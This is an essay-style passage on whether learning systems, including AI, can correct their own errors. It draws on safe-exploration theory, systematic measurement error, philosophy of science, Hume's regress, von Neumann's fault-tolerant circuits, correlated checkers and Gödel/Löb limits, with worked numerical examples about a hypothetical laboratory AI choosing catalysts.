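Such results depend heavily on the mentor. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, any method either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. An agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that the agent could learn if no mistake were fatal. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this exception to agents that also seek reward. Assuming that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, they prove that its average shortfall from the mentor's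 performance and its rate of questions both go to zero.

The bound on the average shortfall shrinks slowly, in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power −1/(2n + 2), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10.

Developers can let an agent make its mistakes in simulation, where they do no harm, as they do with self-driving cars. But a simulator contains only what its builders know. If they programmed catalyst B from the old report, it would succeed in 30% of simulated trials, and the AI would learn nothing new about the real B however many trials it ran. A test in a small vial is better because it uses the real catalyst, and an explosion would destroy only the vial. It could still miss a danger that appears only in a full-sized reactor, where heat escapes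 more slowly. Plaut and colleagues make a similar objection to training only in controlled laboratories, arguing that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet something new after it leaves.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to make sure a child can break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknown risks to avoid. An AI would likewise need someone who already knew roughly which mistakes would be fatal.

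### Exploring when every hypothesis is false

All these guarantees for general environments require the agent's hypothesis space to contain the truth. Dai and colleagues found that when it doesn't, exploration by Thompson sampling may achieve nothing.

The simplest failure occurs when the same action is best under all the false hypotheses. Thompson sampling explores only by acting on the hypotheses it draws, so the AI that considers only success rates of 30% and 50% for B uses A whichever rate it draws. It never tries B and never learns which rate is closer to the truth.

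When the hypotheses disagree, the agent does explore, but the outcome depends on how they are wrong. Dai and colleagues give the example of a seller choosing between two models of demand, both wrong about how strongly customers react to price. If the models overestimate the reaction, the seller eventually settles on one price permanently, and it may be the worse one. If they underestimate it, the seller may switch between the two prices forever. Sales at the high price are lower than either model predicts, which supports the model in which the low price is better, and sales at the low price are higher than either predicts, which supports the other model.

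Such endless swings become rarer as the number of hypotheses grows. Dai and colleagues calculate that if the errors of m models are random and symmetric, the chance that the evidence can balance among all of them is 2^(1−m), which is 1 in 2 for two models and 1 in 512 for ten. An agent with many false hypotheses will therefore usually discard most of them, and explore less as it does so.

Designers can instead force the agent to test things whatever it believes, for example by making it choose at random in a fixed share of runs. This can correct an AI that has settled on the wrong one of two theories, if the share is large enough. One such AI settled on success rates of 60% for A and 30% for B, when the rival theory gave 40% for A and 80% for B. On average, each run of A gives 0.12 bits of evidence for the AI's theory, and each run of B gives 0.77 bits for the rival. The AI will change its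 mind in the long run only if it uses B in more than about 13% of its runs.

No amount of forced testing is enough alone for the AI that considers only 30% and 50%. If it tries B in 1% of its runs, then after 10,000 runs it will have about 100 trials of B, which will only make it almost certain of 50%. But if it also checked those trials for surprises, it would have a reason to look for another hypothesis. Under Thompson sampling, it would never have collected the data for this check.

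## Which errors repeated experiment removes and which it leaves

Repeating an experiment removes some errors but has no effect on others. However often an AI tests catalyst B, it sees the results only through its instruments. With the doubtful detector, even after endless trials, the AI put the chance that B was good at one in a million, which was an extreme case of this common problem.

Repeating a measurement averages out random error, which varies from one measurement to the next, but leaves systematic error, or bias, which pushes every measurement the same way. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, gives thermal expansion, which changes an object's dimensions, as an example of systematic error. He adds that scientists discover the sources of systematic error only gradually, as independent groups compare their results, so published uncertainties always omit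 some of them.

Suppose the thermometer in the laboratory's reactor reads 2 degrees too high on average, and single readings scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The AI takes n readings and averages them. Each reading is the true temperature plus the bias b plus a random error, so the average is wrong by b plus the average of n random errors. If those errors are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. Squaring the total error and taking its expected value gives

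$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The cross term disappears because the random errors average zero. The square root of this quantity is the typical error, which the table gives for b = 2 and σ = 5. The last column shows how often the usual 95% interval around the AI's average would contain the true value if the AI ignored the bias.

| Readings | Typical error (degrees) | Error the AI expects from the scatter alone | Chance that its 95% interval contains the true temperature |
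|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 93% |
| 25 | 2.24 | 1.0 | 48% |
| 100 | 2.06 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.05 | practically zero |

From the seventh reading on, the bias contributes more to the error than the scatter does. Going from a hundred readings to ten thousand improves the estimate by only six hundredths of a degree, but the AI then considers the estimate ten times as precise. More data therefore makes the AI's stated confidence much less reliable.

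A thermometer bias that is the same for both reactions does not affect a comparison between them. To find out whether B's reaction runs hotter than A's, the AI can subtract one average from the other, which cancels the bias. A hundred readings of each give the difference to within about 0.7 degrees. Subtraction would not remove the doubtful detector's suspected fault, because that fault affected only B.

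### What does remove a bias

An AI can remove a bias by comparing the instrument with a standard whose errors are independent of the instrument's. Melting ice is at 0 °C, so if a hundred readings of it average about 2 degrees, the AI can subtract that average from its other results. The correction adds some random error, but the typical error in the reactor's temperature still falls from 2.06 degrees to 0.71. More readings now help again, and with ten thousand each of the ice and the reactor, the typical error falls to 0.07 degrees.

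This works only if the thermometer's error is the same in the reactor as in ice. A thermometer with a stretched scale could be right at 0 °C and several degrees off at 150 °C, so a careful experimenter would check it at more than one temperature.

Another remedy is to change the method. In his oil-drop experiment of 1912, the physicist Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged drops of oil move through air. Fifteen years later, his value turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three times his stated standard deviation, because he had used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986, *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*). Measuring more drops would not have corrected the error, since the same figure entered every calculation. Physicists noticed the problem when a method based on X-rays and crystals, which did not depend on the viscosity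 of air, gave a higher value.

Using many methods can turn a systematic error into something like a random one. If thermometers of different makes have independent biases that centre on zero and are typically 2 degrees in size, the average over 16 makes will typically have a bias of about half a degree. Repeated readings within one laboratory can't do this. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, notes that laboratories often based their estimates of error on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such control reduces the scatter but holds the bias constant, so the bias can't be detected from the scatter.

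The AI can also look for a prediction that would fail if the bias were real. Suppose it suspects that its thermometer reads 2 degrees high. When the thermometer's readings average 100 °C, the true temperature would be 98 °C, so a crystal that melts at 99 °C should stay solid. If the crystal melts, the suspicion was wrong.

### When no available experiment can separate two accounts

The thermometer's readings in the reactor depend only on the sum of the true temperature and the bias. An average of 82 degrees fits a temperature of 80 with a bias of 2. It fits 82 with no bias equally well, or 85 with a bias of −3. The temperature is therefore not identifiable, in the sense that Doob's theorem requires, from these readings. More generally, let θ₁ and θ₂ be two accounts, each of which describes both the world and the instruments. No data can separate them if

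$$P(x \mid \theta_1, e) = P(x \mid \theta_2, e)$$

for every experiment e that the learner can run and every result x. The learner's odds between them then stay where its prior put them.

A second thermometer doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it adds an unknown bias along with its measurement. Ten thermometers give ten averages but leave eleven unknowns, namely the ten biases and the temperature. The AI can work out exactly how much the thermometers differ from one another and still not know whether they are all too high. The ice helps because the AI already knows its temperature, so it adds a measurement without adding an unknown. But this again assumes that the bias is the same in ice as in the reactor, and if that might be false, there is another unknown. The AI always needs some assumption from outside the data to determine the temperature, such as the assumption of independent,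 centred biases for the 16 makes of thermometer.

Since the definition covers only the experiments that the learner can run, a new instrument can distinguish between accounts that the old ones could not. The detector will never show whether B makes the right product or a by-product that looks like it, but the two would probably differ in melting point or in how they behave in the next reaction. Today's ambiguities may therefore not be permanent, because an AI that can design new instruments can resolve some that an AI with a fixed set of sensors cannot.

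The AI would have to think of the by-product, though, or at least have some reason to measure a property it usually takes for granted. The new instrument would also need checking. Some accounts predict the same result for every experiment anyone could run today, such as the view that emeralds will stay green and the view that they will turn blue after next Tuesday.

Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, argues that philosophers who make too much of that last kind of case confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable. That seems right about the emeralds. But his argument is less reassuring when a learner starts with a strong false belief, because the belief affects which rival explanations look reasonable. To the laboratory AI, for example, a broken detector seemed a million times more reasonable than a good catalyst.

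### How often stated uncertainties have been too small

Scientists try to allow for systematic error in the uncertainties they publish, but past measurements suggest that they often allow too little. Henrion and Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, with later and more precise ones. They defined a surprise index as the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old value. This share would be about 2% if the old uncertainties were right and the errors followed a bell curve. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports actual figures of about 10% to 40%.

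Experimental results can agree with each other and still be wrong. Six measurements made before 1973 of how far certain particle decays break a symmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and Henrion and Fischhoff report that nobody had found an explanation in the experimental procedures.

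In a much larger study, *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) found the same pattern in many other fields. He analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For pairs of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined standard uncertainty. The table shows how often this ratio was large.

| Field | Pairs differing by more than 2 uncertainties | Pairs differing by more than 5 |
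|---|---|---|
| Expected for a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

In the comparisons between laboratories, several groups measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected value or one another's results. Bailey says large disagreements usually come from unexpected systematic effects, though some come from plain mistakes.

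Errors this large also make it less likely that averaging across instruments will remove their biases. The term σ²/n assumes a finite variance, but the curve Bailey fits to individual results in the laboratory comparisons has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. If the tails really extend that far, halving the typical error of an average takes about eight times as many laboratories, instead of the usual four. The median would avoid this problem, but neither the median nor the average removes an error that most of the laboratories share.

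Bailey describes how experimenters repeat measurements at different times and places and with different instruments to see whether the results change. At LEP, a large particle collider near Geneva, physicists had been measuring the mass of a particle called the Z boson for five years before better monitoring revealed odd variations in the accelerator's magnetic field. They traced the variations to electric trains, whose current was leaking through the ground and along the collider's vacuum pipe. Such checks can miss a systematic error if it is small or doesn't depend on the conditions that experimenters vary. Experimenters also can't change all the apparatus, methods, theory and people at once.

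The historical record also gives the optimistic claim some support. Bailey finds that measurement uncertainty in nuclear and particle physics typically halves about every 15 years. Shlyakhter found that successive measurements of the free neutron's lifetime came closer and closer to the modern value. However, their errors did not shrink relative to the stated uncertainties, and many exceeded two standard errors.

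Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, describes similar behaviour in the recommended values of Planck's constant. The values converged over the decades, but several times, as between 1950 and 1952, they jumped by more than their error bars. He points out that physicists can't check a measurement against the true value, because the true value is what they are trying to find. He therefore suggests treating accuracy as something scientists achieve gradually by correcting errors.

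Scientists have therefore been better at improving their estimates than at judging how accurate those estimates are. An AI that works in the same way could make steady progress and still be overconfident at every stage. Overconfidence may also slow its progress. Hammitt and Shlyakhter show that in many problems of risk analysis, people who understate their uncertainty will underestimate how useful another measurement would be. The laboratory AI that saw no reason to test B had a more severe form of this problem.

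An AI could correct for some of this by learning how wrong past estimates have been. Shlyakhter proposes widening stated uncertainties by a safety factor based on the errors in similar estimates. On Bailey's figures, the factor would have to be large. A range that covers 95% of the disagreements about physical constants must extend to 7.2 combined uncertainties, compared with about two if the disagreements followed a bell curve. Weather forecasters are much better calibrated, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute to making many similar forecasts and learning the outcomes quickly. An AI could get such feedback on a prediction of tomorrow's catalyst yield, but it would be hard to get on an estimate of a physical constant.

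### Whether the method of science corrects itself

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) thought science deserves trust because its method is self-correcting. A conclusion may be wrong at any stage, he wrote, but "the further application of the same method must correct the error". In *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, Mayo (2005) defends this idea but acknowledges that even Peirce's sympathetic readers have mostly thought he could not sustain it.

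The idea works well for estimating a rate. If the AI wrongly thinks B succeeds in 30% of trials, counting enough trials with a sound detector both reveals the error and gives it a better figure. Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, objected that for science to correct itself in the full sense, its method must both expose false theories and replace them with theories closer to the truth. Beyond simple estimates, he argued, Peirce had supported only the first of these. Mercury's orbit illustrates the difference, since astronomers knew of the problem for decades before anyone had the right theory.

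Mayo's defence depends on what Peirce meant by testing. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the results agree with it and the test would very probably have revealed an error had the hypothesis been false. Peirce contrasted this with what he called the "pooh-pooh argument", which accepts a claim just because nobody has found evidence against it. A false claim accepted this way may eventually be corrected "with a bang", in Mayo's words.

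Tests of the thermometer can vary greatly in severity. Suppose the AI claims that its thermometer has no bias, and tests the claim in melting ice with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it takes a single reading, a bias of 2 degrees will go undetected 93% of the time, so passing the test is almost no evidence for the claim. If it averages a hundred readings, the same bias will go undetected only 2% of the time. Ten thousand readings of the reactor that agree with one another don't test the claim, because they would agree whatever the bias was.

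Peirce also refused to give hypotheses prior probabilities. They would make sense, he wrote, only "if universes were as plentiful as blackberries", so that someone could count the ones in which a hypothesis was true. An AI that followed him would ignore its odds of a billion to one against B. If B succeeded in eight of ten trials, the AI could reject "B is poor", because a poor catalyst would do at least that well only about once in 630 attempts. The Bayesian AI typically needed 39 trials to reach even odds. But an AI that used Peirce's rule to screen a million poor catalysts would approve about 1,600 of them.

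Later tests can correct mistaken approvals of that sort. Mayo points out that if a striking result was a fluke, experimenters who repeat the test will rarely get it again. This is a convincing account of how scientists remove errors they have thought to test for, but it only partly answers Laudan. Severe tests can establish that B succeeds more than half the time, and the AI needs little more than that to choose a catalyst, but such tests would not have led astronomers to general relativity.

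### How to know that an instrument is good

A severe test also needs an instrument that would have revealed the error. Mayo says that severity depends on an appropriate link between the data and whatever produced them, such as the reliable calibration of a scale. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1985 that attempts to establish such a link can be circular, a problem he called the experimenters' regress. As Franklin summarises it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress* (1999), a correct result is one that a good instrument gives, and a good instrument is one that gives the correct result.

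Collins's best-known example is the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium bars had detected them. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. To tell whether Weber's detectors or the others were at fault, physicists needed to know whether the waves were there, but they were using the detectors to find that out.

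The obvious reply is to calibrate the instrument by giving it a known input and checking whether it responds correctly. Weber's critics fed pulses of energy into their bars and showed that their method of analysis was better than his at finding them. Weber answered that real waves might not resemble the pulses. Collins concluded that calibration can't settle such a dispute alone. According to Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Collins thought that an agreement essentially external to the experiments breaks the circle. Franklin replied that calibration is a reasonable strategy that lets physicists validate results independently of how they interpret them.

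Franklin seems right about most instruments. An ice bath can show that a thermometer reads 2 degrees high, even if nobody knows the reactor's temperature. Collins's argument is stronger when the thing measured may differ from everything available for calibration, but even then a different kind of instrument can help. In 2017, laser-based detectors recorded gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars, and about two seconds later a satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky. A fault in the lasers could not have caused the gamma rays, so the match in time and direction was evidence for both results.

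An AI working alone can reason in Collins's circle. If it is sure that B succeeds in 30% of trials, it will accept a detector that reports 30% and send one that reports 80% for repair. Physicists may have done something similar. Bailey finds that physics measurements agree better when they are published close together in time, which suggests that shared expectations or methods influence them. For instance, measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the modern one.

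The AI can avoid this by deciding how to calibrate the detector before it sees any results for B and keeping to that decision whatever the results are. It still needs to test samples that contain the by-product, because only those can expose the detector's fault.

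## The argument that self-correction must be imperfect

When the AI calibrates its detector, it relies on its own judgement that the calibration was sound. It could check that judgement too, but only by more reasoning of the same kind. Many people conclude from this that an AI can never fully correct itself. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whenever a system checks a belief, it uses some faculty, such as its memory, its arithmetic or its instruments.
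2. Every faculty can err.
3. A check on the check also uses a faculty, and that one can err too.
4. So however many checks the system makes, error always remains.

The premises are hard to deny, but the conclusion is ambiguous. It may mean that the system can never be certain it is free of error, that its error rate can't approach zero, or that its error rate stays large.

The premises support only the claim about certainty. Let eₙ be the chance that a belief is still wrong after n checks. If every check can fail, eₙ is above zero for every n. But a quantity can stay above zero and still approach it, as the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … does. To show that the error rate can't approach zero, the argument would also need the premise that eₙ never falls below some constant c > 0. To show that the rate stays large, it would need a large c. Neither premise follows from the fact that faculties are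 fallible.

The premises don't even show that the system has made a mistake. A proof that a thousand mathematicians have checked could still be wrong, but that possibility is no reason to think it is wrong.

### Hume's regress

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a similar argument with a much stronger conclusion in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that the rules of mathematics are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them. A careful reasoner should therefore consider how often his reasoning has misled him before, and lower his confidence accordingly. But his estimate of his own reliability might also be mistaken, so he must correct for that, and then for possible mistakes in the correction. Hume thought that each step reduces confidence and that the steps never end, so the result is "a total extinction of belief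 and evidence".

He did not think this happens to anybody. He wrote that nature makes people judge as it makes them breathe, and that long chains of doubt about doubt are too strained to affect what they believe. He could find no error in the argument, and took its failure to persuade as a sign that belief depends more on feeling and custom than on reasoning. An AI might lack this natural protection, so for an AI it matters whether the argument is sound.

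Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, tests Hume's argument on an example. Suppose you have solved a quadratic equation, a mistake would cost you $1,000, and you have solved such equations correctly 95% of the time. Insurance against a mistake is then worth $50 to you. Hume's first step is therefore sensible, and even useful, but problems arise when he repeats it.

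The best-known reply comes from Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, and the philosopher D. G. C. MacNabb revived it in the twentieth century. They said that if you check your work and the check is favourable, you should become more confident, even though the check is fallible. Bayes' rule supports this. Suppose you start out 95% confident in an answer, which is odds of 19 to 1, and a checker approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. Its approval raises the odds to 171 to 1, or 99.4%. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the checker is worthless and approves half of everything. The likelihood ratio falls to about 4.6 and the odds to 87 to 1, or 98.9%, which is still above 95%. Further doubts about the checker could bring the odds down towards 19 to 1, but no lower, unless it might be more likely to approve wrong answers than right ones.

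Hume could answer that his doubt was about the 95% itself. This doubt does lower confidence, but not to nothing. Suppose the answer has a 95% chance of being right if your estimate of your reliability is sound, and a 50% chance if it isn't. If q is the probability that the estimate is sound, the probability that the answer is right is

$$0.95\,q + 0.5\,(1 - q).$$

You may have misjudged q as well, so the same formula applies to q, and to each judgement above it. Your confidence in the answer goes from 95% to 92.8%, then 91.7%, then 91.3%, and it never falls below 90.9%. Each new doubt removes less than half as much as the one before. Readers of Hume have often multiplied the probabilities instead, which would take 95% below 50% after 14 steps. But multiplying assumes the answer is wrong whenever any judgement further up is unsound, and a person who misjudges his own reliability may still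 have solved the equation correctly.

The regress would destroy belief if the answer had only a 5% chance of being right when the estimate was unsound. Repeated doubt would then bring confidence down to 50%, which is complete indifference. Something similar happens to a message passed along a line of people who each sometimes get it wrong. Millican suggests that Hume may have thought of repeated checking in this way, but points out that Hume gives no argument for the comparison.

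Millican himself objects that reason does not require anyone to keep going. You can estimate your reliability at equations because you have a record of solving them. To go one level up, you would need a record of how accurate your past estimates of your reliability were, and few people have one. Beyond that there is no evidence to use, so further steps add no information. This seems right, and it applies to an AI too, although an AI could keep better records than a person and so might usefully go a level or two higher.

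Part of Hume's conclusion survives these replies. According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a study of how philosophers have received the argument, Reid criticized it harshly but agreed in the end that reason can't be defended by reason. This limits how certain a reasoner can be, but it doesn't set a minimum on how often the reasoner is wrong.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The claim that a system's error rate can't approach zero is also a claim about engineering, and the mathematician John von Neumann gave the classic reply to it. His lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), published in 1956, asked how to build a dependable machine when every part sometimes fails. He treated error as an essential part of how a machine works, as important to its design as its intended logic.

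The basic tool is a majority vote. Suppose three checkers examine a calculation, and each errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them err, which has probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

If three checkers each err 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority errs 2.8% of the time. With five such checkers the majority errs 0.9% of the time, and with 21 it errs about once in 700,000 cases. Voting helps only if each checker is right more often than not. If each of the three erred 60% of the time, the majority would err 65% of the time.

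A defender of the argument will object that something has to count the votes, and that it can err too. Von Neumann's machines allowed for this. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) describes how the scheme works, in the form that later researchers gave it. The machine runs several copies of the same computation side by side, and at intervals it passes their results through majority gates, which are themselves unreliable. Let e be the error rate of the copies going into a vote of three, and ε the chance that the gate reports the opposite of the true majority. The error rate coming out is

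$$e' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3e^2 - 2e^3).$$

If the gate fails 1% of the time, one round of voting reduces an error rate of 10% to 3.7%. Further rounds reduce it to 1.4% and then 1.1%, and it settles at 1.03%. If the gate fails 20% of the time, voting raises the error rate from 10% to 22%, then 27%, and on towards 50%. A vote of three can remove more errors than the gate adds only if the gate fails less than one time in six.

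This threshold is important because it means the parts have to be good enough, but neither they nor whatever corrects them has to be perfect. *Shannon-inspired Statistical Computing to Enable Spintronics* (2017) reports that von Neumann proved his construction works for any logical function if each part fails at most 0.73% of the time, and that it cannot work if each fails one time in six or more. Later researchers found the exact limit, which depends on how many inputs each part has. "Works" here means only that the output is right more often than wrong, however large the computation. Without correction, errors would build up until the output of a long computation was no better than a guess.

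One remaining limit is that an answer carried on a single wire can't be more reliable than the last part it passed through. As *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010) notes, a noisy circuit always has some chance of giving the wrong output. Von Neumann got round this by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires and taking the value on most of them as the signal. If each wire is independently wrong 1.03% of the time, most of the wires in a bundle of nine will be wrong about once in 70 million cases. Someone who wants a single answer still has to read the bundle, but the machine may be able to act on it without a reader. In the laboratory, nine small motors, one per wire, could push on the same valve, so that it moves whichever way most of them push.

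So a system made entirely of fallible parts can have an error rate as low as its designer wants, if it has enough parts. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was still unhappy with his findings, because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, a blog post about error correction in people and machines, similarly argues that people correct some kinds of mistake well but others too poorly to reach the threshold. It argues that an AI that designed itself would have no reason to leave such gaps, and could make practically no errors whenever it chose to make the effort.

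### When all the checkers make the same mistake

That prediction depends on the assumption, made in the calculations above, that the checkers err independently. Suppose each checker still errs 10% of the time, but all of them err on the same 2% of cases. The table compares this situation with the independent one.

| Number of checkers | Majority errs if all errors are independent | Majority errs if 2% of cases fool every checker |
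|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

With shared errors the rate never falls below 2%, so a thousand such checkers do worse than five independent ones. Shared errors thus create the minimum error rate that the argument needs but its premises don't establish. *Odds Law* (2026), which extends von Neumann's result from computing to problem-solving, also stresses that correlation between checkers limits the benefit of adding more.

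Checkers can share errors, just as thermometers can share a systematic error, and an AI that checks its own work is likely to have many such errors. Suppose a hundred copies of the laboratory AI vote on whether to test catalyst B. They all learned from the same mistaken report, so they all vote for A. The vote corrects an arithmetic mistake made by one copy, but it does not correct the false belief they all hold.

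*Odds Law* also mentions that a weak checker gets worse when a system tries hard to pass it. Suppose the AI keeps proposing explanations for a strange result until one passes its check. One proposal in a thousand is right and passes, while one in a hundred is wrong but also passes. The first proposal to pass will then be wrong about ten times out of eleven, even though the checker rejects nearly 99% of wrong proposals. Adding copies of the same checker does not help, because the same wrong proposals pass them all.

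The argument about self-correction therefore depends on how much error the checkers share, which we can learn only from evidence about particular systems, such as experiments on how well language models correct themselves. Designers can also change how much error is shared by training checkers on different data or having them use different methods. They can add physical tests too, because whether a flask gets hot does not depend on what the AI has read.

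The blog post raises two other difficulties. First, a system can correct an error only if something can recognise it as one, and for many questions nobody can say exactly what would count as an error. The post argues in response that recognising a mistake is often much easier than having the right idea. That is true of a proof or a chess problem, but less clearly true of a plan for the next twenty years. Second, too much correction might suppress the loose associations that creative thinking needs. The post suggests that an AI could think loosely first and then check its important conclusions rigorously.

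### What theorems about logic show

Some people think mathematics has proved that no system can fully check itself. They usually cite Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931. It applies to any formal system (a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them) that can express ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. If such a system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove that it is consistent.

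A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 extends this from consistency to trust. Suppose a system could prove, of some statement P, "if I can prove P, then P is true". That looks like the least a reasoner should believe about its own proofs. Writing □P for "the system can prove P", Löb showed that

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then it proves } P.$$

So the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. If it could prove this for every P, it could prove everything, including falsehoods. Gödel's theorem follows when P is the statement "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, saying that it is true if provable amounts to saying that it has no proof, and so that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent.

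These theorems matter to an AI that changes its own program only after proving that the new version will reason soundly. If the new version uses the same axioms, the AI can't prove that everything the new version proves will be true. But the theorems don't show that either version makes mistakes. Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, yet nobody has found a contradiction in it. Even if it could, the proof would provide little reassurance, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

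*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes two more obstacles for a program that rewrites itself. The first is Rice's theorem, which the paper takes to mean that a program can't verify that its new versions are still getting smarter. The second is that a system may need far more intelligence to understand itself as it grows more complex, so it may lose its earlier ability to analyse itself. The second obstacle is a real possibility, but the first is overstated. Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every possible program. It doesn't rule out verifying a particular program, and an AI could limit itself to changes it knows how to verify.

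A reasoner can also assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it treats every logical consequence as already known. A perfect Bayesian has to be at least as sure of any true statement about the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that avoids this problem. It treats its probability for a statement as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Roughly, an algorithm of this kind is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs fairly quickly on a computer can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

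This condition forces the algorithm to correct itself. Suppose its price for some statement fell towards zero although its axioms did not refute the statement. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. He would never spend more than a dollar, but his possible payout would grow without limit. This can't happen to a logical inductor, so the price has to stay above some minimum. Garrabrant and colleagues show that you could set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on the 23rd day, and it would still be a logical inductor and recover. A Bayesian learner that assigned zero probability to a true hypothesis could never recover.

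Logical inductors also develop accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, and learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. This is a partial answer to Gödel and Löb, because the algorithm comes to trust its own reasoning to a high degree without having to prove that it is sound. It never becomes certain of this, because its axioms can't prove their own consistency, and even in the limit it gives a probability below 1 to anything they can't prove. This fits the earlier analysis of the premises, since the system corrects its mistakes without ever being certain of itself. The algorithm is not a design for a working AI, though. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical", because it wastes computing power and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

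A newer theorem seems at first to support the argument against self-correction. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), in the proceedings of the 2026 computing conference FORC, proves that no AI system can be accurate, be trusted and reason at human level all at once. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at *human level* if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

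Their proof concerns deciding whether a program always finishes. For any AI system A, they construct a program G that takes another program P and a record T as input.

- G first checks whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P always finishes. If it isn't, G stops.
- If it is, G runs P on the pair (P, T), waits for the result, and gives a different one.

If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P will finish. But A can never conclude this about G. If it did, G could take itself and a record T of that conclusion as input. It would then have to run itself on that same input and give a result different from its own, which is impossible. Someone who trusts A can therefore prove in a few lines that G always finishes, while A has to answer "don't know".

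A avoids a mistake by giving no answer. The theorem assumes a system that never errs and shows that such a system must leave some questions unanswered, so it is not evidence that every system must err. A could also follow the same short proof as far as "if I am accurate, G always finishes", but it can't drop the "if". People who trust A can, because they assume it is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior to AI in general.

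They prove a similar result for systems that need only be calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system that always finishes, some program finishes with a probability of at least 99%, but the system will say nothing about it. They acknowledge that these are worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. If someone retrains A to handle G, the same construction gives a new program that defeats the retrained system. A chemist will rarely ask about a program built out of the AI he is using, so the theorem matters very little in the laboratory.

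### Improving by thought alone

A different limit applies to an AI that tries to improve itself without learning anything new about the world. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) considers the fear that an AI might rapidly make itself superintelligent by rewriting its own program. In the model he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Growth is exponential if effort grows with intelligence and resistance stays constant, but it may only be steady if resistance grows too.

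Benthall then asks how a Bayesian learner could become better at prediction, and lists four things it could improve:

| What the learner could improve | What limits the improvement |
|---|---|
| How accurately it computes Bayes' rule | It can do no better than compute the rule perfectly |
| How fast it computes | Its hardware |
| Its prior | It has no basis for changing the prior except data |
| Its data | No known limit, but the data must come from outside |

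Ignorance remains, but this analysis does not suggest that errors of reasoning must, because the limit in the first row is perfection. Even if the laboratory AI computed Bayes' rule perfectly and a million times faster, it would still start at a billion to one against catalyst B and need about 39 trials to reach even odds.

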